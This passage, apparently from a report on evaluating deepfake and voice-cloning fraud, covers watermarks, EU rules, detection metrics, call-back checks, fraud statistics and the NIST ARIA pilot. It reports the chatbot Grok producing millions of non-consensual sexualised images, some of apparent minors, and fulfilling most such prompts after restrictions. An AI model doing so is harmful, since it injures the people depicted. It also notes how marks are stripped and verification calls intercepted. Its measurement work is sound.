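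A missing watermark is weak evidence that a voice is real, because some fake voices are never watermarked and some marks do not survive the phone line. If 60% of fraudulent calls use a product that adds a watermark, and half of those marks survive, only 30% of fraudulent calls carry a readable one. If a caller was equally likely to be fake or genuine before the check, the chance of a fake after the software finds no mark is still 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.5), or 41%.

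Origin records are easier to lose. The signature reveals tampering, but Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) note in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* that re-encoding or a screen capture can remove the whole record. They do not measure how often this happens. They also point out that a record shows where content came from but not why it was made, so a labelled satire and a fraud made with the same software could carry the same information. A phone call does not carry the record, because the line transmits sound and not the file that holds it.

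Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act now requires marks of this kind. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin in *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The EU published the omnibus, an amending law, on 24 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

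The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary code drafted by independent experts, sets out one way to comply. In most cases it requires both a digitally signed record in the file and an imperceptible watermark, on the grounds that no single technique currently meets all four legal requirements. Plain text cannot carry a signed record, so it needs only a watermark, and very short texts need neither. The code also describes optional, richer information about a file's origin, which IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, takes to mean C2PA. Companies must also offer a detection tool, normally free, that recognises the marks their own systems add.

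The Code makes detectors that work without marks optional, because its drafters did not consider them mature enough to meet the legal standard. The results on *DF26* support that judgement. But the Code leaves the testing of marks largely to the companies. Until there are recognised methods and benchmarks, a company may rely on its own documented tests, which the authorities can review. An outside evaluator who wants to know whether a product's watermark survives a phone line should ask for those tests or use the detection tool to run new ones.

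About 190 organisations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed by the end of July 2026. Of the six voice-cloning companies that Consumer Reports tested, only Resemble AI is listed under its own name among the signatories for marking (European Commission, 2026). The others may comply in another way, but they must then show the authorities that their methods are adequate.

Under the Code, companies should forbid users from removing the marks in a file's metadata, but providers of open-source models need only include a warning in the documentation. Someone planning a fraud would presumably ignore both the ban and the warning.

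### Labels and belief

Under Article 50(4), anyone who uses an AI system to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial, but a fraudster will not do so. A label on a deceptive clip therefore usually has to come from a platform or phone company that has found a mark or trusts a detector. If they find nothing, the clip will have no label.

An experiment on labels therefore has to measure belief in unlabelled items too. In a hypothetical example, people who see no labels believe 50% of fakes and 75% of genuine videos. Others see the same videos with labels on 30% of the fakes. They believe only 20% of the labelled fakes, but they take the absence of a label as reassurance and believe 60% of the unlabelled ones. Overall they believe 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 60% = 48% of the fakes, only slightly less than the 50% believed without labels. If the labels also make them more suspicious in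 general, their belief in genuine videos might fall to 70%. Measuring belief only in the labelled fakes would show a drop of 30 percentage points and make the labels seem successful.

Ashraf cites the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for the finding that people distrust authentic content more when its origin record is incomplete or falsified than when it has no record. This evidence is second-hand, and Ashraf gives no effect size. If the finding holds, a platform that strips out part of a record could do more harm than one that removes all of it, and a deceiver could discredit a real video by damaging its record. Ashraf predicts that such attacks will increase as C2PA spreads, but has no data on this yet.

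### A correct detection that prevents nothing

Ho and colleagues argue that even a perfect detector might prevent no harm, because the warning could come after the victim has paid, the victim might have no way to check the caller's identity, or the victim might ignore the warning. They separate two questions that a benchmark score leaves open: whether the detector works as well on the generators and channels encountered in use (external validity), and whether correct detection leads to an intervention in time to stop the harm (consequential validity). *Deepfake-Eval-2024* and *DF26* address only external validity.

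Ho and colleagues accept that classifying clips is the right goal for content moderation and forensic work. Their objection applies to claims about preventing fraud. It is weaker where software can block a call without asking anyone, because detection then leads directly to prevention, although a false alarm would block a genuine call from a relative.

For fraud, they propose evaluating whole scenarios instead of clips. Each scenario has much the same fields as the misuse scenario for the call to the grandfather, plus a condition that ends the interaction. Some scenarios are attacks, and others are legitimate interactions with similar features, such as a granddaughter who really is stranded and needs money tonight. Without the legitimate scenarios, a defence could score well by treating every urgent request as fraud.

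The attack prevention rate (APR) and the benign pass-through rate (BPR) are

APR = attacks in which the target does not complete the harmful action / all attacks

BPR = legitimate interactions that proceed without needless intervention / all legitimate interactions

Many attacks fail without any help. To find out what the defence adds, the evaluator needs a control group with no defence:

ΔAPR = APR with the defence − APR without it

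Finally, the decision margin shows whether the defence acted in time:

m = time of the decision − time of the intervention

A positive margin means that the intervention came before the target could complete the action.

Neither APR nor BPR shows how often a warning is right, because that depends on the base rate, the share of all interactions that are attacks. Ho and colleagues work through a hypothetical 100,000 interactions of which 0.1%, or 100, are attacks. A defence with an APR of 90% stops 90 of them. With a BPR of 99%, it also interferes with 1% of the 99,900 legitimate interactions, which is 999. Only 90 of the 1,089 interventions are therefore justified, a precision of 8.3%, with about eleven needless interventions for every attack stopped. If π is the base rate, the general formula is

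precision = π × APR / (π × APR + (1 − π) × (1 − BPR))

| Base rate | BPR | Attacks stopped | Needless interventions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 90 | 100 | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

When the same defence intervenes, it is right about half the time if the base rate of attacks is 1%, but less than 1% of the time if the base rate is 0.01%. The detector's AUC is identical in both cases. At a base rate of 0.1%, cutting needless interventions to a tenth improves precision as much as a tenfold rise in attacks would. Since nobody knows the base rate exactly, Ho and colleagues recommend reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates.

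The example assumes that every prevented attack received an intervention, which fits poorly with the paper's definition of APR. If half of the 90 attacks had failed without a warning being given, the defence would have made only 45 justified interventions, and its precision would be 4.3%.

The framework also includes signs of deception in the conversation. An evaluator would note whether independent evidence supports the caller's claimed identity or authority, whether the requests fit the usual procedure, and whether the caller combines pressure tactics such as urgency and secrecy. The broken phone and the plea not to tell her parents would count against the supposed granddaughter even if her voice were flawless. To test whether these signs help, Ho and colleagues suggest running each scenario with no automated defence, with a media detector only, with conversational signs only, and with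 both.

So far this is only a proposal. Ho and colleagues have not built a benchmark, and they say they have not shown that people can label the conversational signs reliably or that the signs improve prevention. Norms of conversation also differ between cultures, so a rule tuned on American business calls might flag ordinary family calls elsewhere. Analysing what people say on the phone intrudes on their privacy, a problem that checking a caller's identity mostly avoids.

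### The call-back rule

The grandfather has a simple defence that doesn't need a detector. Before sending money to a new account at a relative's request, he rings the relative on a number he has already saved. Suppose his bank's app reminds him to do this whenever he enters a new account. (The numbers and times from here on are invented.)

In the earlier phone experiment, 10 of 200 people tried to pay after hearing a clone, so the APR without any defence was 95%. If 4 of another 200 try to pay when the app gives the reminder, the APR is 98% and ΔAPR is three percentage points. A bank could truthfully advertise that 98% of attacks failed, but about 95% failed without the reminder. The 95% confidence interval for ΔAPR runs from about −0.6 to 6.6 points, so the difference could be due to chance. A real effect of this size would be large, because it would prevent 60% of the attempted payments.

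The BPR depends on what counts as needless interference. Every genuine request for money to a new account sets off the reminder, so the BPR for such requests is zero if any call-back counts. If only a failed payment counts, and 10 of 200 genuine requests fail because the relative does not pick up, the BPR is 95%. Ho and colleagues let the definition depend on the setting, so an evaluator should fix it before the test.

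Restricting the rule to payments also raises the base rate of scams. Suppose that out of 100,000 calls from relatives or supposed relatives, 100 are scams and 900 are real requests for money. Scams make up 0.1% of all the calls but 10% of the 1,000 that ask for money, so a reminder on each of those 1,000 leads to nine calls to real relatives for every scam. That seems a reasonable inconvenience for protecting $2,000, but people would probably soon switch off software that interrupted 999 ordinary family conversations to stop 90 scams.

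The decision margin shows why the timing of the reminder matters. The grandfather hangs up at 6:00 pm, enters the new account at 6:10 and could confirm the payment at 6:12. The reminder appears at 6:10, two minutes before he could confirm, so the decision margin m is two minutes. If a detector analyses the recording and sends him a correct warning at 6:30, the margin is minus 18 minutes. That warning might still help the bank recall the money, but it comes too late to prevent the payment.

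A fraudster who knows the rule will try to get round it, so the test calls should include the line about the broken phone, which gives the grandfather a reason not to ring. Ashraf predicts that as call-back checks spread, criminals will increasingly intercept the verification calls and answer in a cloned voice. There is no data on this yet either, but an evaluator could add a version of the scenario in which an accomplice answers.

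Asking a personal question is another way to check. In 2024 an attempt to impersonate a Ferrari executive failed because the target asked a question that only the real executive could have answered. Ho and colleagues also mention a suspected deepfake job applicant in Japan in 2026, who withdrew when the employer required attendance in person. Both checks relied on information outside the audio and video, and would have worked just as well against a human mimic.

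Two failed attempts are not enough to show how often such checks work, since people who ask a question and get a plausible answer may never learn that they were deceived. The fraudster may also find the answer to a family question in the same videos used to copy the voice. To measure how often the checks work, an evaluator could give the people playing the fraudster an evening to study the granddaughter's public posts, let the grandfathers choose their own questions, and count how many the impostors answer correctly.

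## Measuring misuse and its social effects after release

Once a voice-cloning product is on sale, fraudsters can make calls like the one to the grandfather with no tester listening, and nobody keeps a complete record of them. The police know only about the calls that people report. To calculate a rate from these reports, an evaluator needs a numerator, such as the number of people who paid, and a denominator, such as the number who received a call, but every available source has incomplete data on both.

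| Source | What it counts | Missing from the numerator | Missing from the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' threat reports | Accounts the developer caught and banned | Misuse it did not notice, and misuse of other systems | Accounts it examined |
| Incident databases | Events that reached the news | Events nobody reported | All uses of the system, including failed attempts |
| Fraud statistics | Complaints from victims | Victims who stay silent or do not know that AI was involved | People the fraudsters approached |
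| Platform audits | Posts or advertisements on one service | Private messages and other services | People who saw the content and believed it |
| Victim surveys | People who say it happened to them | Victims who do not know or will not say | People who declined to take part |
| Experiments on trust | Changes in belief during a study | Effects that build up over years | How often people meet fakes in ordinary life |

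### Banned accounts, incident records and surveys

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish threat reports about accounts they have banned. These reports are often the only public evidence of what deceivers ask a hosted model to do, but the companies choose which cases to describe. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that helped romance scammers write messages. That figure doesn't show how many users succeeded in defrauding someone or how many victims there were.

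Trends in bans are also hard to interpret. If a developer bans 500 accounts one year and 1,000 the next, misuse may have doubled, or the developer may have gained customers or improved its detection.

A random sample would be more informative. Suppose a developer with a million accounts has reviewers read the history of 10,000 chosen at random, and they find eight fraudsters. The best estimate is then 800 fraudsters in total, with a 95% interval from about 400 to 1,600. If the developer had caught 200 over the same period, it would know it was missing at least half. The estimate would still leave out fraudsters whose requests looked innocent to the reviewers.

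One record in an incident database can represent almost any amount of harm. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) covers about 3 million images made with the chatbot Grok. OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026) covers a news agency's later test of the same chatbot. Counting records gives the two equal weight. The first record's summary, which the database labels as AI-generated, also describes all 3 million images as non-consensual, although the group that produced the estimate had classified only what the images showed.

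Surveys can reach victims who never complained to anyone. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries, and 2.2% said they had been victims of sexual deepfakes. Victims who didn't know that such images of them existed would have answered no. False positives also matter when the rate is this low. If 1% of respondents misread the question and wrongly answered yes, they would make up nearly half of the apparent victims. The survey also predates the surge in images from Grok, so the current rate may well be higher.

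### What the fraud statistics count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers 1,008,597 complaints that the public made to the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. The center marked 22,364 of these complaints as AI-related. They involved losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of all losses, including $632 million from investment scams and $19 million from romance scams.

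The FBI classes calls like the one to the grandfather as "distress" scams. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to such scams, but it is unclear whether the figure covers all of them or only those in which the victim mentioned AI.

A complaint counts as AI-related if it mentions AI. This leaves out victims who did not realise that a voice or message was synthetic, and the FBI believes there are many. SecureWorld, in *FBI* (2026), therefore calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". The figure is probably too low, but it is not strictly a floor, because a complaint can mention AI even if the fraudster used none. Someone who lost savings to a fake investment in an "AI trading robot" would presumably count, even if a person had written every message. The FBI did not record the category before 2025, so these data cannot yet show whether AI-related fraud is growing.

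The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) received more than a million reports of impostor scams in 2025, with losses up nearly 20% to $3.5 billion. These figures do not separate scams that used AI from those that did not. Reports of fraudsters posing as government bodies rose by 40%, which the FTC attributes partly to text messages about unpaid road tolls, a scam that does not require voice cloning.

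Americans reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. An FTC official attributed part of the rise to a sharp increase in people reporting losses of $100,000 or more, and said reported losses are only a fraction of actual losses.

The figures for 2024 are more consistent with the effects of a more persuasive technology. The number of fraud reports was stable, but the FTC found that the share of people who lost money rose from 27% to 38%. Total losses rose by only 25%, so the average loss per victim must have fallen by about 11%. Better deception could explain this pattern, but so could a shift towards scams that take smaller sums from more people.

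Complaint data don't include people who hung up on a scammer. Platforms have some of this missing information because they know how many users saw a scam. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission stated in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had generated billions of impressions in the EU. Some showed AI-generated public figures recommending investments, but the Commission did not say what share did. Impressions also don't measure how many people were deceived, since one user may scroll past the same advertisement 20 times.

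### Counting the images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social media platform X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. Grok's account posted the results publicly. Few viewers can have mistaken them for real photographs, so the main harm was to the people shown rather than to viewers. But because the posts were public, outsiders could count the misuse, which they can't do with private phone calls.

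In the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used data from an analytics company to count the images Grok posted. It posted more than 4.4 million from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. The reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that at least 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

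The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports counts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group. The group took a random sample of 20,000 Grok images from 29 December to 8 January and classified 12,995 as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. Scaling up to its total of about 4.6 million images, the group estimated that 3,002,712 were sexualised, including 23,338 that probably showed children.

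The larger estimate has little sampling error, with a 95% interval from about 2.97 to 3.03 million, but the method is not precise enough to justify reporting seven digits. The interval for the images of children is proportionally wider, from about 19,000 to 28,000, because the estimate depends on only 101 images. Small errors of judgement also affect this estimate more. If reviewers had wrongly identified a sexualised child in one of every 1,000 images, about 20 of the 101 would be mistakes.

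Sampling error therefore cannot explain the gap between 1.8 and 3 million. The different totals cannot explain it either, because 65% of the Times's 4.4 million would still be 2.9 million. Most of the gap must come from differences in whom each team counted and what it called sexualised. The campaign group included men and children, and it counted anyone in revealing clothing such as swimwear.

A third count supports this explanation. For *Grok Unleashed*, an AI Forensics report, Bouchaud collected 20,000 of Grok's images from 25 December to 1 January. People in minimal attire appeared in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Women in minimal attire therefore appeared in about 43% of all the images, close to the Times's 41%, although the two periods barely overlap. Bouchaud also found that 2% of the images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. This is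 consistent with the campaign group's 0.5%, which covered only sexualised images of children.

Estimates of the rate varied even more. Indicator cites the detection company Copyleaks, whose conservative count was about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, when the surge was just beginning. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports up to 6,700 sexualised images an hour, more than 100 times the Copyleaks rate. Copyleaks counted only the images it saw and judged non-consensual.

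Some writers then dropped the qualifications. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. That figure was a central estimate, not a minimum, and the campaign group did not use a legal definition of a sexualised image.

On 8 January, X restricted image creation by Grok's public account to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. About a week later, X announced that nobody could use the account to put real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, where people generate images in private. A count of public posts would therefore have shown a fall even if some users had moved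 to the app or website.

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters tested Grok's new limits. According to Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated. Five days later, Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts (67%). The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 32 percentage points to a rise of 3, so there may have been no improvement. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts, which shows that refusal was technically possible.

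These retests measure the share of requests fulfilled, while the January counts measure volume, so neither can replace the other. Reuters also had no comparable test from before the restrictions, so its results cannot show how much the restrictions helped.

Several governments, including those of Britain, India, Malaysia and France, opened investigations in January. By October the British regulator, Ofcom, was deciding whether X had met its duties to protect people from illegal content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). X had changed its systems to block pornography for unverified users, so Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content and the handling of complaints.

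A European Commission spokesman called the images illegal on 5 January (Fortune, 2026), but the Commission's investigation was still open in early December. An EU ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

EU law already required X to assess the risks of its service. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok, and that one had classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". A platform that decides what its own risk assessment covers can leave out the part of its service that causes harm. Outside researchers cannot always fill the gap. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* reports that X blocked research on the subject by the organisation AlgorithmWatch.

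### When genuine recordings lose their force

The lawyers Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage people gain by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. Fraud statistics cannot capture it, because there is no fake to report. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a military commander before the International Criminal Court who claims that the voice giving an unlawful order on a recording is a clone of his. Even if the judges do not believe him, the claim can help him procedurally.

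*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as a problem of inference. It is one minus the probability that a recording is genuine, given what the audience knows. Suppose that people think a share g of recordings are genuine, that a share s of the genuine ones carry a signed origin record, and that nobody can forge a signature. For an unsigned recording, the dividend is then

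D = (1 − g) / (g(1 − s) + 1 − g)

If people think 90% of recordings are genuine and none carries a signature, D is 10%. If 80% of genuine recordings carry one, D falls to zero for signed recordings but rises to 36% for unsigned ones, because a missing signature is now a reason for suspicion. Origin records can therefore protect a newspaper with modern cameras while making it easier to dismiss a witness whose phone does not sign its videos, or whose file lost its signature when somebody reposted it.

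The formula shows how much doubt would be reasonable, but measuring how people respond takes an experiment. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who read or watched reports of real political scandals. Some then saw the politician falsely claim that the story was misinformation. This claim raised support for the politician more than an apology or silence did when the evidence was a written report, but it was largely ineffective when the evidence was a video.

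That is direct evidence that the dividend exists, but the result for video may be out of date. The experiments predate generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3, and viewers who have seen their output have more reason to believe a politician who calls a video fake. Repeating the video experiments every year would show whether viewers are becoming more likely to believe such claims.

During the war in Sudan, a public figure named Ardol tweeted that a recording of his voice was an AI fake, though investigations found it authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) compared the public's responses to his tweet with responses to a tweet that carried an actual deepfake. People trusted Ardol's tweet less and were more uncertain about it, and one reply told him that he was not important enough for anyone to fake.

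Distrust of the tweet may well mean distrust of the denial, as in that reply, so it doesn't necessarily show that the liar succeeded. The study concludes that the false allegation deceived relatively fewer people than the real deepfake did. The extra uncertainty could still have helped Ardol. But the comparison covers only two tweets about different events, so it can't separate the effect of the allegation from the public's opinion of the man who made it.

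### Deepfakes and elections

Studies of the 2024 elections found less deception than many people had feared. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examined cases that the magazine Wired had collected from around the world. Half of them were not deceptive, and most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024) identified 27 viral items in the British, French and European Parliament elections and found no evidence that these items meaningfully changed any result.

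*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites similar findings from Allcott and Gentzkow's 2017 research on false news. Exposure was concentrated among people who already agreed with the content, and its measured persuasive effect was small. That research predates convincing deepfakes of politicians.

A small effect is also very hard to detect. If a deepfake reached 10% of voters and changed the votes of 2% of them, it would change 0.2% of all votes. That could decide a very close race, but an opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Studies that find no evidence of an effect may therefore have missed a small one that mattered. They do rule out the large swings that some commentators had predicted, at least for the elections studied.

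The main objection to these studies is that vote totals are the wrong measure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that if fakes persuade few voters, the harm is that people feel free to disbelieve genuine recordings. Deepfakes can also humiliate a candidate or drive her out of politics without changing any votes. These are good reasons to measure trust and harm to candidates as well, but a claim that a deepfake changed the result of an election still requires evidence about votes.

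### Growth rates and projections

Companies that sell identity checks often publish steep growth rates for deepfakes, and they profit from the alarm this causes. If such a company finds 10 deepfakes in a million checks one year and 100 in a million the next (invented figures), it can truthfully announce a rise of 900%, although the share of checks with a deepfake has gone from 0.001% to 0.01%. The rise could also be due to a better detector or to new customers in an industry that attracts more fraud, such as cryptocurrency trading. These companies rarely publish enough data to rule out such explanations.

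Projections can be just as weak. In 2024 the consultancy Deloitte forecast that generative AI could raise fraud losses in the United States from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027, or 32% a year. The starting figure is close to the $12.5 billion the FBI recorded in losses from all internet crime in 2023, yet news stories often present the $40 billion as the cost of AI fraud.

At 32% growth a year, the forecast would reach about $21.4 billion in 2025. The FBI's total for all complaints that year was close to this, at $20.9 billion, but complaints that mentioned AI accounted for only $0.9 billion of it. Even if the forecast is accurate for all internet crime, it does not measure AI's contribution.

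### How much of a change is due to AI

To attribute a change in fraud to AI, an evaluator has to estimate how much fraud would have occurred without it, and that estimate can depend almost entirely on the method. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT was released in November 2022. If losses had kept rising by the same dollar amount each year, they would have reached about $19.5 billion in 2025. The actual figure was $1.4 billion higher, and someone might attribute the difference to AI. If losses had instead kept rising by the same percentage, they would have reached $39.6 billion, and AI would seem to have prevented nearly $19 billion of crime. Neither conclusion is credible, because much else changed over those years. For example, reported losses to scams that began on social media were eight times as high in 2025 as in 2020, according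 to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026).

Comparing cases that involved AI with those that did not is also misleading if the cases differ in other ways. These averages are the FBI's loss figures for 2025 divided by its complaint counts.

| Type of crime | Average loss, all complaints | Average loss, AI-related complaints |
|---|---|---|
| All types | $20,700 | $39,900 |
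| Investment | $118,500 | $145,100 |
| Business email compromise | $123,000 | $224,100 |
| Romance and confidence | $40,100 | $30,400 |
| Technical support | $44,700 | $33,900 |

The average loss is almost twice as high when the victim mentions AI, in part because a larger share of these complaints involve investment scams, which cost victims far more than most other crimes. Among romance and technical support scams, the complaints that mention AI have lower average losses. The high average for business email compromise, in which fraudsters trick companies into sending payments, comes from only 135 complaints, so a few very large thefts could account for it.

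A better approach compares the change in reports after a release with the change in a group that the release did not reach. Suppose, using invented figures, that a voice-cloning product launches in English but not in Polish. Reports of fake distress calls then rise from 1,000 to 1,500 a year among English speakers and from 1,000 to 1,300 among Polish speakers. The Polish increase suggests that English reports would have risen by about 300 without the product, so the product accounts for about 200 of the 500 extra reports. This estimate assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. News coverage of voice cloning could break that assumption by prompting more English speakers to report scams. An open model that can already generate Polish speech could also break it by increasing fraud in the comparison group.

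Publicity can also change behaviour even when capability changes little. Grok posted about 14 times as many images in the nine days from 31 December as in the nine days before. Conger and colleagues date the surge in interest to 31 December, when Musk shared an image that Grok had made of him in a bikini. An evaluator who checked only model release dates could have missed the cause.

Confirming that a scammer used AI does not show that AI caused the loss. The scam-compound workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT every day, but their employers had run the same frauds without it. In the hypothetical phone experiment, the clone raised attempted payments only from 3% to 5%, so six in ten of the payments attempted with the clone would have happened without it.

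If cloning also made calls cheaper, so that fraudsters made 200,000 a year instead of 100,000, attempted payments would rise from 3,000 to 10,000, and AI would account for 70% of them instead of 40%. But if the fraudsters made the extra calls instead of sending fake toll messages, some of the harm from the calls would replace harm from the messages. Evaluators therefore have to track total fraud losses as well as losses to cloned voices.

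## Combining the results into a release decision

Before releasing a voice-cloning product, a company might have a similarity score, a fulfilment rate, results from a few experiments on people and a table of fraud losses. The company can't simply add these numbers up, because they are in different units and come from different groups of people. They also need to concern the same attack, which they wouldn't if the capability test used celebrities reading the news, the experiment used strangers' voices and the loss figures covered fake investments.

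### Three kinds of test on the same task

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept the task constant in its ARIA pilot. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure and is separate from the unpublished report on the Arlington exercise. Five organisations submitted seven applications, all text chatbots.

The testers used harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) explain in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* that this removes the dangerous content but keeps the behaviour testers want to study. In TV Spoilers, the chatbot had to discuss a series without revealing what happens after a given episode, which represented guarding private or dangerous information. In Meal Planner, it had to respect allergies and diets, which represented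 the risk of a system serving some groups worse than others. Pathfinder, a travel planner, represented the risk of a system confidently stating falsehoods.

Each application went through three kinds of test. In model testing, an engineer ran a short script, such as one that asked for the plot of *Friends* with no spoilers after a certain episode. In red teaming, people tried to make the chatbot break its rules. In field testing, people used it normally and then filled in a questionnaire. NIST calls these "testing levels", but the first two belong mostly to the capability level and the third to the human interaction level. The pilot did not measure effects on society.

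Seven annotators then judged 508 dialogues. NIST converted their judgements and the testers' answers to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. The table shows the scores NIST (2025) published for three of the applications, with a plain average added in the last column.

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
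| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 | 1.99 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 3.38 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 | 4.16 |

The overall score is the highest of the three in every row, and *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) confirms that this is by design. NIST takes the maximum at the top level and uses means or medians at every level below.

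An average would have cut application C's score from 6.30 to 4.16 and hidden how badly it did on the scripted prompts. For application A, the good result in model testing would have offset its weaker results against people who tried to break it.

### What the maximum leaves out

Taking the maximum also has drawbacks. Application C's 6.30 comes from small samples, and taking the maximum carries that uncertainty into the final result. Greenberg and colleagues give several possible reasons why field testing looked so much better: users may have missed problems that annotators spotted, the model may do badly on automated single prompts, or the script may not resemble ordinary meal planning. Each would call for a different response from the developer, who cannot tell from the 6.30 which one applies.

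Averaging at the lower levels also hides high scores on single items, and taking the maximum afterwards can't recover them. Application A's 0.72 is the mean of five items, four of which scored close to zero, while the fifth, for broken rules, scored 3.00. Under red teaming, application B scored 5.40 for broken rules, but averaging with milder items reduced its red-teaming score to 3.55. Its overall score of 4.29 therefore came from field testing, where users found the answers unhelpful and incomplete, although the 5.40 is more important to somebody worried about misuse.

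Even that item combines two ways an application could break its rules, releasing forbidden information and withholding permitted information, so a high score could result from either.

Application B also shows a problem with relying on users' reports. Field testers gave it a risk score of 0 for revealing spoilers, while annotators scored its rule-breaking in the same kind of test at 3.26. The annotators' score also counts withheld information, which may explain the gap. But someone who has not seen an episode may not recognise a spoiler, just as someone who has been deceived may report that nothing was wrong.

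The scores have no margins of error, and NIST warns that comparing the three applications is not meaningful because each had a different task. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* says the project is not designed for oversight or certification, so a developer should not treat a low score as permission to release.

The pilot also did not test deception. No application impersonated anybody, and no tester tried to deceive a third person. The falsehoods in Pathfinder were the system's own errors. A chatbot that doesn't reveal the end of a TV series might still write a romance scam. The pilot is useful here because its method follows one task through several kinds of test. NIST has since listed a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations, dated September 2026, and published a draft guide to building customised assessments, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

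How to combine results on deceptive misuse depends on how the tests relate to each other. The maximum score suits several tests that look for the same fault, because one of them may find what the others missed. When the tests cover successive steps of a single attack, evaluators should multiply the probabilities that each step succeeds, because the attack fails if any step does. To defraud a grandfather, for example, a caller needs a usable voice clone, a product that will make it, a listener who believes it and a bank that sends the money. A product that clones voices perfectly but reliably refuses to clone strangers' voices would get a terrible maximum score, yet add almost nothing to fraud. The report should still include the cloning score, since the refusals may stop working.

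### Estimating the harm

Multiplication also gives a rough estimate of the total loss:

harm = number of attempts × success rate × loss per success

Suppose a fraud ring makes 1,000 calls a year without a voice-cloning tool and 5,000 with one (the figures are invented).

| | Calls | Success rate | Loss per success | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 1,000 | 2% | $2,000 | $40,000 |
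| With the tool | 5,000 | 3% | $2,000 | $300,000 |

The success rate per call rises by a factor of 1.5, but the harm rises by a factor of 7.5. An experiment on single calls would measure only the rise in the success rate. Someone who applied its result to the original 1,000 calls would predict a loss of $60,000 and miss $240,000 of the $260,000 increase.

In this example, the tool would do more harm even if it made each call less convincing. With 5,000 calls, the success rate would have to fall to 0.4% before the total returned to $40,000. An evaluator therefore needs evidence of both whether people believe the voice and how much time and money the tool saves, which an uplift trial can record.

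The estimate's accuracy depends on the accuracy of its inputs. The next table shows the estimate after changing one input at a time for the calls made with the tool, and then after changing all three together.

| Input changed | Low value | Total loss | High value | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 2,000 | $120,000 | 10,000 | $600,000 |
| Success rate | 2% | $200,000 | 5% | $500,000 |
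| Loss per success | $1,000 | $150,000 | $4,000 | $600,000 |
| All three | | $40,000 | | $2,000,000 |

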